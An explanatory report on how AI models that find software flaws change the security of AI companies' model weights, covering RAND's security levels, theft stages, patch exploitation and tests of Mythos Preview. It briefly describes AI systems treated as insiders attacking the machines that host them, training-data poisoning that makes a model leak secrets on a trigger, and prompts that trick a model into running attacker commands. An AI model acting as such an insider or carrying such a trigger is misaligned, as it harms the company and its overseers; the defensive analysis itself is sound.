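# What AI-found software flaws mean for the security of AI companies and their model weights

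## What AI companies protect, and how a software flaw can expose it

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. The model could find previously unnoticed mistakes in software and turn them into working attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it could do this in every major operating system and every major web browser. In the technical document that accompanied the model, Anthropic said it was holding the model back because of the size of the jump in capabilities. It gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could start repairing important software first. According to a company statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, everyone else had to wait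 for better safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful acts.

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, to the general public in June, after a two-month wait. The public version had safeguards against hacking, some of which Anthropic lifted for vetted users.

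Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable models) run on much the same operating systems, browsers and cloud services as everyone else, so a flaw that a model finds in this software may well affect the machines that hold the model. CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model.

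A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its setup that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw. Attackers often need several exploits in sequence, called an exploit chain, because the first gets them only part of the way. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects only the machines where it is installed. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists and defenders have little to look for.

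Old flaws also do a lot of damage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), describes how the intruders who got into the password manager LastPass started by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A patch for that flaw had existed for more than two years. With Mythos Preview, the delay came earlier, in producing the patches. When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found.

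### Weights, and why anyone would steal them

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A frontier model's file takes up terabytes. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

The most obvious reason to steal a model's weights is that they are expensive to produce. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Today's most powerful models require billions in investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. In 2024 RAND put the cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture,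 the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

A thief who copies the weights also escapes the company's supervision. Customers reach the model through the company's servers, where filters can block requests and staff can close accounts. Neither safeguard applies to a copy on someone else's machines. The NTIA, a US government agency, noted that others have less chance to monitor misuse when people run a model on their own computers. It was writing about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but the same is true of stolen models.

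Mythos Preview added another reason to protect model weights. By withholding the model, Anthropic kept a flaw-finding tool away from attackers, but that works only as long as nobody copies the weights. Someone who did would have the tool without vetting or filters, and could use it to attack other targets, including Anthropic itself. This risk is especially serious for internally deployed models, which a company uses itself but has not offered to the public in that form, because outsiders may not yet have a comparable tool to find and fix the same flaws.

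An intruder might want a company's training methods as well as its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of theft. A stolen weight file is a single model, ready to use, whereas a thief with enough chips, data and engineers can apply a stolen method, such as a better way of selecting training data, to every model they train afterwards. Methods are also harder to protect, because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some are so compact that an overheard phone call could reveal them. An ordinary flaw in a laptop or a chat program may therefore be enough to expose a method.

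AI companies also protect customer data. Users' questions and documents pass through the same servers as the weights, and sometimes through the same chips. In January 2024 researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run) that could let a malicious program read GPU memory belonging to another program on the same machine. RAND noted that this memory might hold a model's responses as well as its weights.

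Finally, an intruder could alter a model and leave it in place. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists sabotage and the poisoning of training data alongside theft among the threats to AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described one version, in which an attacker plants training data so that the finished model reveals company secrets in response to a trigger. A tamperer needs write access to the model file or its training data but does not have to move terabytes out of the company, so measures that watch for large transfers would miss the tampering. RAND's 2024 study left this danger outside its scope, so a high score on its scale indicates protection against theft, and only indirectly against tampering.

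### The software around the weights

A company cannot simply lock its model weights away. RAND distinguished five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, the company's own use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. The public service has to respond over the internet at all hours, so the company cannot cut it off from the network. Several layers of software separate outsiders from the weights, and the AI company wrote little of that software itself.

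| Part of the system | What it does | Who has to fix a flaw in it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff laptops and phones | Give employees access to code, documents and internal tools | Makers of the operating system, browser and other programs |
| Login systems | Check who someone is and what they may open | Often an outside identity provider; the company sets the rules |
| Cloud accounts | Control rented computers and storage | The cloud provider for the platform; the AI company for its own settings |
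| Operating systems and virtual-machine software | Run programs, and keep customers on shared hardware apart | Open-source maintainers, software vendors, cloud providers |
| Container software | Packages programs so that many can share one machine | Mostly open-source maintainers |
| GPU drivers | Let programs use the AI chips | The chip maker |
| Machine-learning libraries | Supply the building blocks for training and running models | Open-source projects, many with large technology firms behind them |
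| Servers that answer users | Pass requests to the model and return its output | The AI company, on top of other people's libraries |
| Training code and internal tools | Build, test and manage the models | The AI company |

For the last two rows, the company can write its own patch the day it learns of a flaw. With open-source software, it can sometimes repair its own copy. For everything else, it has to wait for a supplier's fix and install it, or switch off the affected part. The flaw may become public during that wait. RAND described this happening with PixieFail, a set of flaws in start-up software that many computer makers had built into their products. Each maker had to issue its own fix, and the flaws became public before all of them had done so. Installing an available fix can also take time. Gekker and colleagues listed cost, integration work and a shortage of capable staff among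 the causes of delay.

The virtual-machine row matters because nearly everything in the public cloud depends on virtual machines. A cloud provider runs the programs of customers who do not trust one another on the same physical computer, and a program called a virtual machine monitor keeps them apart. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview found a flaw in one commercially used monitor that could let a malicious customer write into the host computer's memory. Mythos Preview did not manage to build a working exploit from the flaw, though an attacker could conceivably combine it with others. As cloud customers, AI companies rely on this kind of software but do not maintain it.

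RAND was more pessimistic about the layers specific to AI, which it said were weak because people write machine-learning software quickly. Its examples include flaws that let attackers run their own code through TorchServe, a program for serving models, and through a widely used library from the company Hugging Face. Serious flaws in GPU drivers kept turning up at a high rate, and in 2024 RAND knew of no public programme that paid outsiders to report them. Some of this will have improved in the two years since, but the dependence on suppliers will not have changed much. Third-party code then made up a large part, often the majority, of most organisations' software.

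### How a theft would proceed

To steal model weights, an attacker has to get into the company's systems, gain wider access, reach the weights and copy them out. An unknown software flaw is much more useful at some of these steps than at others.

An attacker can get into a company's systems by exploiting a software flaw to run code on one of its machines, or by logging in as an employee. Logging in tends to be cheaper. RAND put the market price of a single zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the software, while a ready-made service for tricking people out of their logins, including the second login step, cost $400 a month. In 2022 an intruder got into Uber purely by deceiving staff. A stolen password works as well as a zero-day for getting in, so attackers who want to save money will try the password first. Hardware security keys, small devices that resist fake login pages,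 make passwords much harder to abuse, so a company that requires them pushes attackers back towards software flaws.

Once inside, the attacker usually holds an ordinary account on an ordinary laptop and needs more access. A flaw in the operating system may turn a limited user into an administrator, who can read other people's passwords out of the machine's memory and use them to open further machines. NotPetya, a destructive program that caused more than $10 billion of damage worldwide, spread by taking passwords from memory and using them on other machines. An attacker may not even need to do this, because programmers regularly leave passwords and access keys in shared code. RAND was particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which its interviewees had described. A few people, for example in technical operations, the legal department or law enforcement, may be able to open very sensitive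 material for administrative or compliance reasons or in an emergency, and this access bypasses many of the other defences.

How easily a thief can steal the weights depends on how staff access them. If researchers can open the file directly, a thief needs only one researcher's login. RAND recommended that staff instead work through a narrow interface that runs the model but never hands over the file. A stolen login then only lets the thief put questions to the model. To get the file, the thief has to find a flaw in the interface or the layers beneath it, or a forgotten copy that is less well guarded. An unknown flaw is most useful to the thief at this point, and it becomes more useful as the company's other defenses improve.

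The last step is exfiltration, copying the data out of the owner's systems. The data's size helps the defender because large transfers take time. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. An egress limit caps how much data can leave the network in a given time. With a limit of one megabit per second, the same terabyte takes about three months. A stolen password doesn't help an attacker raise the limit unless it belongs to someone who can change it. A software flaw can help if the limit is enforced by software, which is why RAND asked for hardware limits at its higher security levels. RAND's experts argued heatedly over the idea, with some considering such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, and others considering them useless against a serious attacker and ruinous for legitimate work.

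### RAND's attackers and Security Levels

How much protection an AI company needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a Security Level for each. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions in 2026 and used the same classes for their work on training methods.

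| Class of attack | Comparable to | Budget | Who | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
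| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

The discussion about frontier developers mostly concerns the upper three levels. SL3 should stop organised criminals and a company's own staff, and *Financial Times* sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic at about that level or slightly below it in late 2026, ProtoThema reported. To reach it a company cuts down the number of people and programs that can touch the weights, introduces the narrow interface, and puts two independent layers of security around the file. It also has to assume that an attacker may already have a zero-day or a job at the company. Gekker and colleagues would add the company's models to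 the list of possible insiders, since they treated AI systems that attack the machines hosting them as a threat worth modelling. (Some of those authors work for firms that sell AI security services, as the paper discloses.)

SL4 should stop the routine operations of capable states. The leading states can each run more than a hundred such operations a year. At this level RAND no longer trusted software alone at the critical points. It wanted hardware-enforced limits on output, four independent layers of security, and confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip processes it. The security team should be able to find zero-days itself.

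SL5 addresses the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. RAND describes this level more cautiously than the lower ones, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations. Apart from the copies that serve users, the weights sit behind eight layers of protection on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND considered this level out of reach and expected that a company would need help from the national security services to achieve it. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues still listed confidential computing for weights and a tamper-proof hardware module to hold them among the measures the field should develop or put in place.

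RAND recommends a rising number of security layers to defend against zero-days. It argued that an attacker with fifty zero-days is a different problem from one with two, because the first can break the monitoring software as well as the barriers meant to keep attackers out. Suppose that an attacker has one chance in ten of getting through any given layer, and that the layers fail independently. The chance of getting through four layers is then one in 10,000. If a large stock of zero-days raises the chance per layer to one in two, the chance of getting through all four rises to one in 16. Real layers share operating systems and suppliers, so the attacker's chances would probably be higher than these figures.

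The scale covers much more than resistance to software flaws. RAND listed 38 routes to the weights in nine categories, and by a rough count only eight depend directly on a mistake in code: four ways of running unauthorised programs, two kinds of weakness in login and encryption systems, flaws in machine-learning software, and prompts that trick a model into running an attacker's commands. Most of the other thirty need no unknown flaw. They include guessed passwords, badly configured databases, bribed employees, hidden microphones, stolen laptops, compromised suppliers and, at the extreme, military force. One route, distillation, involves no break-in. An outsider asks a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers, which copies some of the first model's abilities without access to its weights. Strength against one category does not make up for weakness in another, so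 a company that patched every software flaw within an hour could still have its weights stolen by a disgruntled engineer.

The levels rest on expert judgement, since nobody has run thefts against companies at SL3 and SL4 and compared the results. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the higher levels ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker to believing that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

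The OC classes are also defined by an attacker's people, time and money, and they date from 2024. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. If attackers get models like that, a group with an OC2 budget could gain some of the skills of OC3 or OC4, though not a state's wiretaps, legal cover or agents. RAND defined each security level by the attacks it stops, so a company that keeps the same defenses might still drop from SL3 to SL2 as attackers improve.

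## Arguments over whether attackers or AI companies gain

Some observers expect AI companies to become harder to steal from, because they can use flaw-finding models on their own systems and usually have the strongest models first. Others expect attackers to gain, because a company depends on a lot of software it cannot fix, and one remaining flaw may be enough to let them in. Still others think both sides worry too much about code, since a thief can often get in through an employee, a password or a supplier.

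### The case for the companies

An AI company normally has a new model for weeks or months before outsiders can use it, and it never releases some models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) drew attention to a model that Anthropic calls Model 2 and intends to use only internally. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of the public Fable 5. A company can use such a model to search its own systems for flaws that the models on sale would miss.

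The company can also read its own source code. An outsider who attacks a private program often has only the compiled version, the machine instructions that computers run, and has to work backwards from it. This advantage is shrinking. Anthropic wrote that a shortage of people who could do this work used to slow attackers who were studying a patch, and that frontier models have largely removed that bottleneck.

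Most importantly, the company can fix what it finds. Fixing a flaw makes it useless to every attacker who knew about it, including a state that has kept it secret for years. Defenders can therefore reduce a state's stockpile without knowing what is in it, as long as they find some of the same flaws.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has argued more confidently than any other defender that defenders can gain the advantage. Its *The zero-days are numbered* described the contest up to then as roughly a draw. Software makers had quietly accepted that they could not eliminate every exploit, and tried instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Mozilla now thinks defenders can win "decisively". *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), also from Mozilla, gives two reasons for the change: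 the models became much more capable, and Mozilla's staff became much better at directing them, running them in large numbers and filtering out false reports.

Mozilla's situation is unusually favourable, though, because it owns the code, can change any line of it, and sends updates to users itself. An AI company has that control only over the small part of its software that it wrote.

Any frontier developer can afford to search extensively for software flaws. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on about a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen other problems. But a criminal group in RAND's OC3 category, with a budget of up to $1 million, could afford the same search once it had an equally good model.

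Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect defenders to win in the long run. They compare AI models with fuzzers, programs that feed huge amounts of random input to other software and check for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but they are now a standard tool for defenders. The researchers expect the same of language models "eventually", because developers will use them to remove flaws before new code ships. In the short term, attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly, and the transition may be "tumultuous" even if they are careful.

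Anthropic has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells tools that defenders would use, and it gives no date for it. The forecast is also about software in general. A browser maker can recover from a bad year by shipping a better browser, but an AI company whose weights are copied that year can't undo the theft by improving its security later. It might therefore lose sole control of its most valuable model even if Anthropic is right about the long run.

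### One missed flaw, and what layers do to the odds

An attacker needs one working route to the weights, while the company has to close all of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flaw in any one of 50 components would let an attacker reach the weights, and that each component independently has a 2% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can exploit. The chance that all 50 are sound is 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36%, so the attacker has a 64% chance of finding at least one way in. If the company halves the risk in every component, the attacker's chance falls only to 39%. To get it below 10%, the company would have to cut the risk in each component to about 0.2%, a tenth of the starting figure.

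This result is bleak, but it assumes that one flaw is enough for the attacker to succeed. RAND's higher Security Levels are meant to make that assumption false. Arranging the same 50 components in layers, so that the attacker needs at least one flaw in every layer, makes success much less likely.

| Arrangement of the 50 components | Attacker's chance at 2% per component | Attacker's chance at 1% per component |
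|---|---|---|
| Any one flaw is enough | 64% | 39% |
| Two layers of 25 | 16% | 5% |
| Five layers of 10 | 0.02% | 0.0008% |

Layers also make fixing flaws more worthwhile. Halving the risk per component cuts the attacker's chance of success by less than half without layers, but about 25-fold with five, because the reductions in each layer multiply. A good flaw-finding model therefore helps a company with good layers much more than a company with a single weak layer.

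The figure in the table assumes that the five layers are independent. Suppose instead that they all depend on one further program, such as the operating system on every machine, which also has a 2% chance of an exploitable flaw. The attacker's total chance is then back to about 2%, a hundred times the figure in the table. Real networks have many such shared parts, including the login system, the cloud provider's management software and the tools that administrators use to reach everything else. A company deciding where to use its best model to look for flaws should probably start with these shared parts.

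*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, discusses who gets to look for software flaws first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, mostly big vendors. Schneier and Lie thought this sensible for widely used software, which models also handle best because of their training. They worried more about rarer programs, such as those used in industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks. These get less attention from Anthropic and its partners, but an attacker with the right expertise could study them with a model's help.

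AI companies run mostly mainstream software, so they should be among those who benefit from this arrangement. But their data centres also contain network equipment and storage systems with built-in software, called firmware, that few people outside the manufacturer read. CyberScoop, covering a report by Anthropic, described a group of attackers that used AI to examine the firmware of network appliances and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

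### How long a head start lasts

Having the best model first helps a company only if it can fix flaws before attackers catch up. Suppose the company gets its model and finds a flaw on day 0, and attackers get an equally good model on day 90. If the flaw is in the company's own code and it installs a fix on day 30, the flaw is gone 60 days before attackers get their model. If the flaw is in a supplier's software and the fix takes 120 days, the company is exposed for 30 days. The period of exposure is the repair time minus the head start, or zero if the head start is longer.

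The 90 days are invented, but researchers have tried to measure the real gap. They usually compare closed models, which only the developer can run, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without safeguards. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. With a head start of six months, even the supplier's 120-day repair would be finished about two months before open-weight models caught up.

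The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a wider range for slightly older models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A four-month lag would leave no margin after the 120-day repair. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, did not estimate the lag in its summary but judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

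The gap is also wider in building attacks than in finding flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of detecting flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a separate six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. If these scores carry over to real software, someone with the open model may find a flaw about as soon as the AI company does. They would then need human experts to exploit it, and states have such experts.

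Some researchers doubt that the head start was ever as large as Anthropic's announcement suggested. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm AISLE had tried smaller, cheaper, openly available models on flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and had concluded that much of what Mythos Preview could do might already be possible with them. Schneier and Lie cited the same work. However, finding a flaw again is easier than finding it the first time, because the person running the test knows that there is something to find. Schneier and Lie also warned that a model that catches nearly every real flaw may report plausible flaws in correct code. If an attacker has to sift through thousands of false alarms, the model is less useful than its successes suggest.

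The open-weight lag is an imperfect measure of a company's head start for other reasons too. Researchers count the lag from a model's release, but the company may have used the model internally for months before then, which would make its real lead longer. The lead can also be shorter, because some attackers misuse the company's own model instead of waiting for an open one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of people misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026.

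### Patches as instructions for attackers

An attacker can compare software before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, then use that flaw against a company that has not yet installed the patch. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built eight working exploits that ran the attacker's code. The model then worked from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without access to the source code, and produced eight complete exploit chains that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the researchers switched off the models' safeguards.

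Open models can do some of this work too. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code, but had not yet shipped to users, to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update. This secrecy protects them less if an attacker can learn enough from the fix alone.

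In the earlier illustration, this means attackers can start before day 90. Suppose a supplier publishes a fix on day 60 and the AI company installs it on day 75. Both dates fall within the head start, but for those 15 days anyone can study the fix with a weaker model that is already available. For flaws in other people's software, how quickly the company installs patches may therefore matter more than its lead in AI.

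In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that the industry can now use AI to find and fix the flaws in time, and that deploying the fixes is the remaining hard part. AI companies should find this easier than a hospital or a power company, since they control their own machines and employ people who can update them quickly. Deployment will still disrupt their work, especially if updating a driver on thousands of machines means interrupting a training run.

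### Three trends in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has been less optimistic about its own weights than about software in general. In August 2026 it published a Risk Report, one of a series assessing the dangers of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, reads the report's Appendix 6.4, on weight security, as giving three reasons why the weights are becoming harder to protect. The weight-security appendix of the February edition did not list these reasons, although Anthropic already said there that it could not defend against state attackers with new zero-day chains.

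Anthropic's first reason is that it keeps adding computing sites from different providers, some more secure than others. A site that runs a model needs a copy of the weights, so an attacker can target the least secure site. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued earlier that an AI company's weights are no more secure than its computing providers. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on safety and security.) In the 50-component calculation, each new site adds more places where one flaw is enough, unless the weights there have their own layers of protection.

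The report also warns that models are improving faster than defences are maturing, so the skill of determined attackers is outgrowing what a company can reliably stop. This seems to conflict with the forecast that defenders will win, but they could both be true if the forecast is about a later period. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how AI companies should protect their internal models, puts the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit at 9.7 months in 2022 and ten hours in 2026. Few organisations can have sped up their repairs as much.

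The remaining trend gives attackers more motive to steal model weights. Anthropic is checking customers more strictly, limiting their option to have no record of their requests stored, and making distillation harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that the company considers distillation dangerous because the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. All three measures make it harder to use the model's abilities without supervision, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

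How much this matters is uncertain. Stealing weights means breaking into a well-defended company and risking much more serious consequences than distilling a model, which takes accounts and patience. A rival company that gives up on distillation may not turn to theft, though a state that was helping it might. The pressure to switch to theft may also be weak so far because, according to rud.is, Anthropic's newer defences against distillation applied only to Fable 5 and the company called them "not yet highly robust".

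A shorter open-weight lag reduces a company's head start, but it also reduces one of the reasons to steal its weights. If a free model is six months behind, stolen weights give a thief an advantage of about six months, which the thief may decide is not worth the trouble. This effect would be weaker for internal models such as Model 2, which are further ahead of anything a thief could download.

### Whether flaws can run out

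The hope of using up the zero-days that states have stored depends on how many flaws there are. In a 2014 lecture, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the security expert Dan Geer took up a question that Schneier had asked in *The Atlantic* that year, whether flaws are sparse or dense. Removing one serious flaw noticeably improves a program that has six, but makes no measurable difference to one that has 6,000. Geer proposed that the US government buy up flaws at far above the market price and publish them, which would make sense only if they were sparse. Schneier thought they were probably plentiful, in which case American and Chinese searchers would mostly find different ones, and fixing the American finds would barely reduce the Chinese collection.

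How many zero-days an attacker loses when defenders fix flaws depends heavily on how many flaws the software has. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state holds 50 zero-days, that defenders find and fix 400 flaws in the same software, and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If the software has 500 flaws in total, the state loses about 40 of its 50 zero-days. If it has 50,000, the state will probably lose none.

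Nobody can count the undiscovered flaws directly, but how often two parties find the same one gives some indication of how many there are. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection for the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection in a year. At that rate, a state with 50 zero-days would lose about three a year, which it could easily replace. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the underlying flaws became public.

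Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris published a higher figure the same year in *Taking Stock*, estimating that between 15% and 20% of flaws have more than one independent discoverer within a year. They used flaws that people had reported to the makers of popular software such as Firefox and Android, while the RAND collection consisted of flaws that someone had chosen to keep secret. It makes sense that flaws good enough to hide and use would be harder for others to find. The RAND figure is probably more relevant to the flaws that states stockpile.

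Both studies date from when people did most of the searching. AI may increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find, because many organisations will run similar models over the same code. Carlini and colleagues had to assign each copy of Mythos Preview a different file to keep the copies from reporting the same flaw hundreds of times. An attacker with a similar model would presumably find many of those flaws too, which would put defenders who hadn't yet repaired them at a disadvantage to those who had. But overlap between similar models is little evidence of whether AI would find the flaws that human experts found years ago by other methods, and a state's stockpile may contain many of these.

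The supply of usable flaws can also grow, because programmers keep writing new code and better models can exploit flaws that earlier ones could not. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in one part of Firefox 147 into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in a rerun of the experiment. A program may still contain flaws even if nobody has found one for a long time. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that testers had already checked with millions of random files.

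A reader who commented on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) asked how long a project would have to do only security fixes before models no longer found exploits at a worrying rate. This task is easier for an AI company than for the whole world's software, because the company only needs to fix the programs between an outsider and the weights, and it can shorten that list by removing programs. The narrow interface that RAND recommended is useful partly because developers can plausibly fix every flaw in a small program.

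### People, passwords and suppliers

Anthropic wrote in its threat report that AI poses a greater risk by speeding up and widening the whole sequence of an attack than by developing exploits at scale, which many commentators focus on. A small group can now look for targets, try stolen logins, search copied files and move between machines much faster than before, and most of these steps don't require a new software flaw.

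The cases that CyberScoop described support this. In one, attackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters started with a single stolen developer token, a file that works like a password, and had full control of the victim's cloud accounts about three hours later. In another, attackers broke in through a supplier and obtained more than 2,100 access tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. A security team that investigated an alert the next morning would have been too late in the first case, however well the company had patched its software.

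*Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions two security failures involving AI companies. Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, and a wrongly configured website system revealed the model's existence early. According to rud.is, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained the access key by exploiting a flaw in a data collection platform. If so, the contractor incident was partly a problem with people, partly with suppliers and partly with software.

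This view is most convincing for ordinary attackers and moderately protected companies. But its evidence comes from break-ins where attackers had several easy ways in. A company at SL4 or above has closed most of those, so software flaws probably matter more there than they did in past break-ins.

### Facts that would decide the matter

The case that AI companies gain would be much stronger if their models had already found the zero-days that investigators catch in real attacks. A company could check this by keeping a dated list of its models' findings and comparing it with every zero-day that later comes to light in software it uses. A large overlap would mean that defenders are reducing the number of flaws available to attackers. If almost none of the zero-days were on the list, there are probably many more flaws left to find, or the models are searching in the wrong places.

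Repeated searches of the same code would also help show whether a program's serious flaws can be exhausted. A company could freeze a program, except for security fixes, and have each new model search it. If every model finds fewer serious flaws than the last, the program may be running out of them. If each finds as many new ones as the last, exhausting them looks unlikely, at least for programs of that size.

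The argument that attackers gain depends largely on how many days pass between the discovery of a flaw in a supplier's software and the installation of the fix on the AI company's machines. Judging it means comparing that time, for the slowest repairs as well as the average, with the time attackers need to get an equally good model and the shorter time they need to exploit a published patch. The number of layers that share the same operating system or login service is just as important, and a company can count them without waiting for an attack.

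One way to test whether people, passwords and suppliers matter more than code would be to count how break-ins at AI companies and their closest suppliers began. The count would understate the role of code, because investigators can often trace a stolen password or a careless contractor, while an intruder who uses an unknown flaw and disables the monitoring may never be counted.

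## Tests of AI against hardened software and networks

A controlled test can show how an AI model breaks into a system, whereas investigators of a real break-in may never learn how the intruder got in. The testers choose the target, record what the model does and can repeat the attack. They also choose which defences to leave out, and the most important tests of 2026 left out the people who would monitor a real network.

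In some tests, a model must find a flaw in a single program or write an exploit for a known flaw. In others, it must take over a protected part of a cyber range, a simulated company network.

### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

To find flaws, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic started Mythos Preview on an isolated system with no internet connection, alongside a program and its source code, and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, looked for possible mistakes and ran the program to check them. A copy of the model had already rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, so the search could start with files that handle logins or data from the internet. Finally, another copy read the reports and threw out those that were correct but unimportant.

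The researchers searched for unknown flaws because a model's training data may include known ones. They concentrated on mistakes in how programs handle memory, partly because a tool can confirm these automatically. Their findings are therefore unlikely to be false alarms, but we learn less from them about careless login rules or badly configured cloud accounts, which intruders also use.

Anthropic tested exploitation separately. In the Firefox comparison, both models started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the small programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits. Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partway to an exploit in another 29 attempts. Mozilla had already fixed all these flaws in the next version of Firefox. The exploits ran against the engine on its own, so they didn't have to escape the sandbox, the barrier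 that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. In a different case, however, Mythos Preview combined four flaws into a browser attack that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

In a broader test, Anthropic ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside data, across about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on a severity scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in those two mildest grades. It also reached grade 5, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets, which Opus 4.6 never did. An attacker can make thousands of attempts and may need only one success, so even a rate as low as ten in 7,000 can be enough.

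Outsiders could not check most of this at the time, since Anthropic kept the details of unpatched flaws secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that it could later prove it had them in April. It also paid outside experts to review 198 reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

Academic researchers soon built public tests that were hard enough for the new model. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University created ExploitBench, which is described in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). It contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Edge and office programs such as Slack. Many companies have these programs on their staff's laptops. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. A program then checks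 which of 16 steps the model has completed, up to running code of the attacker's choice.

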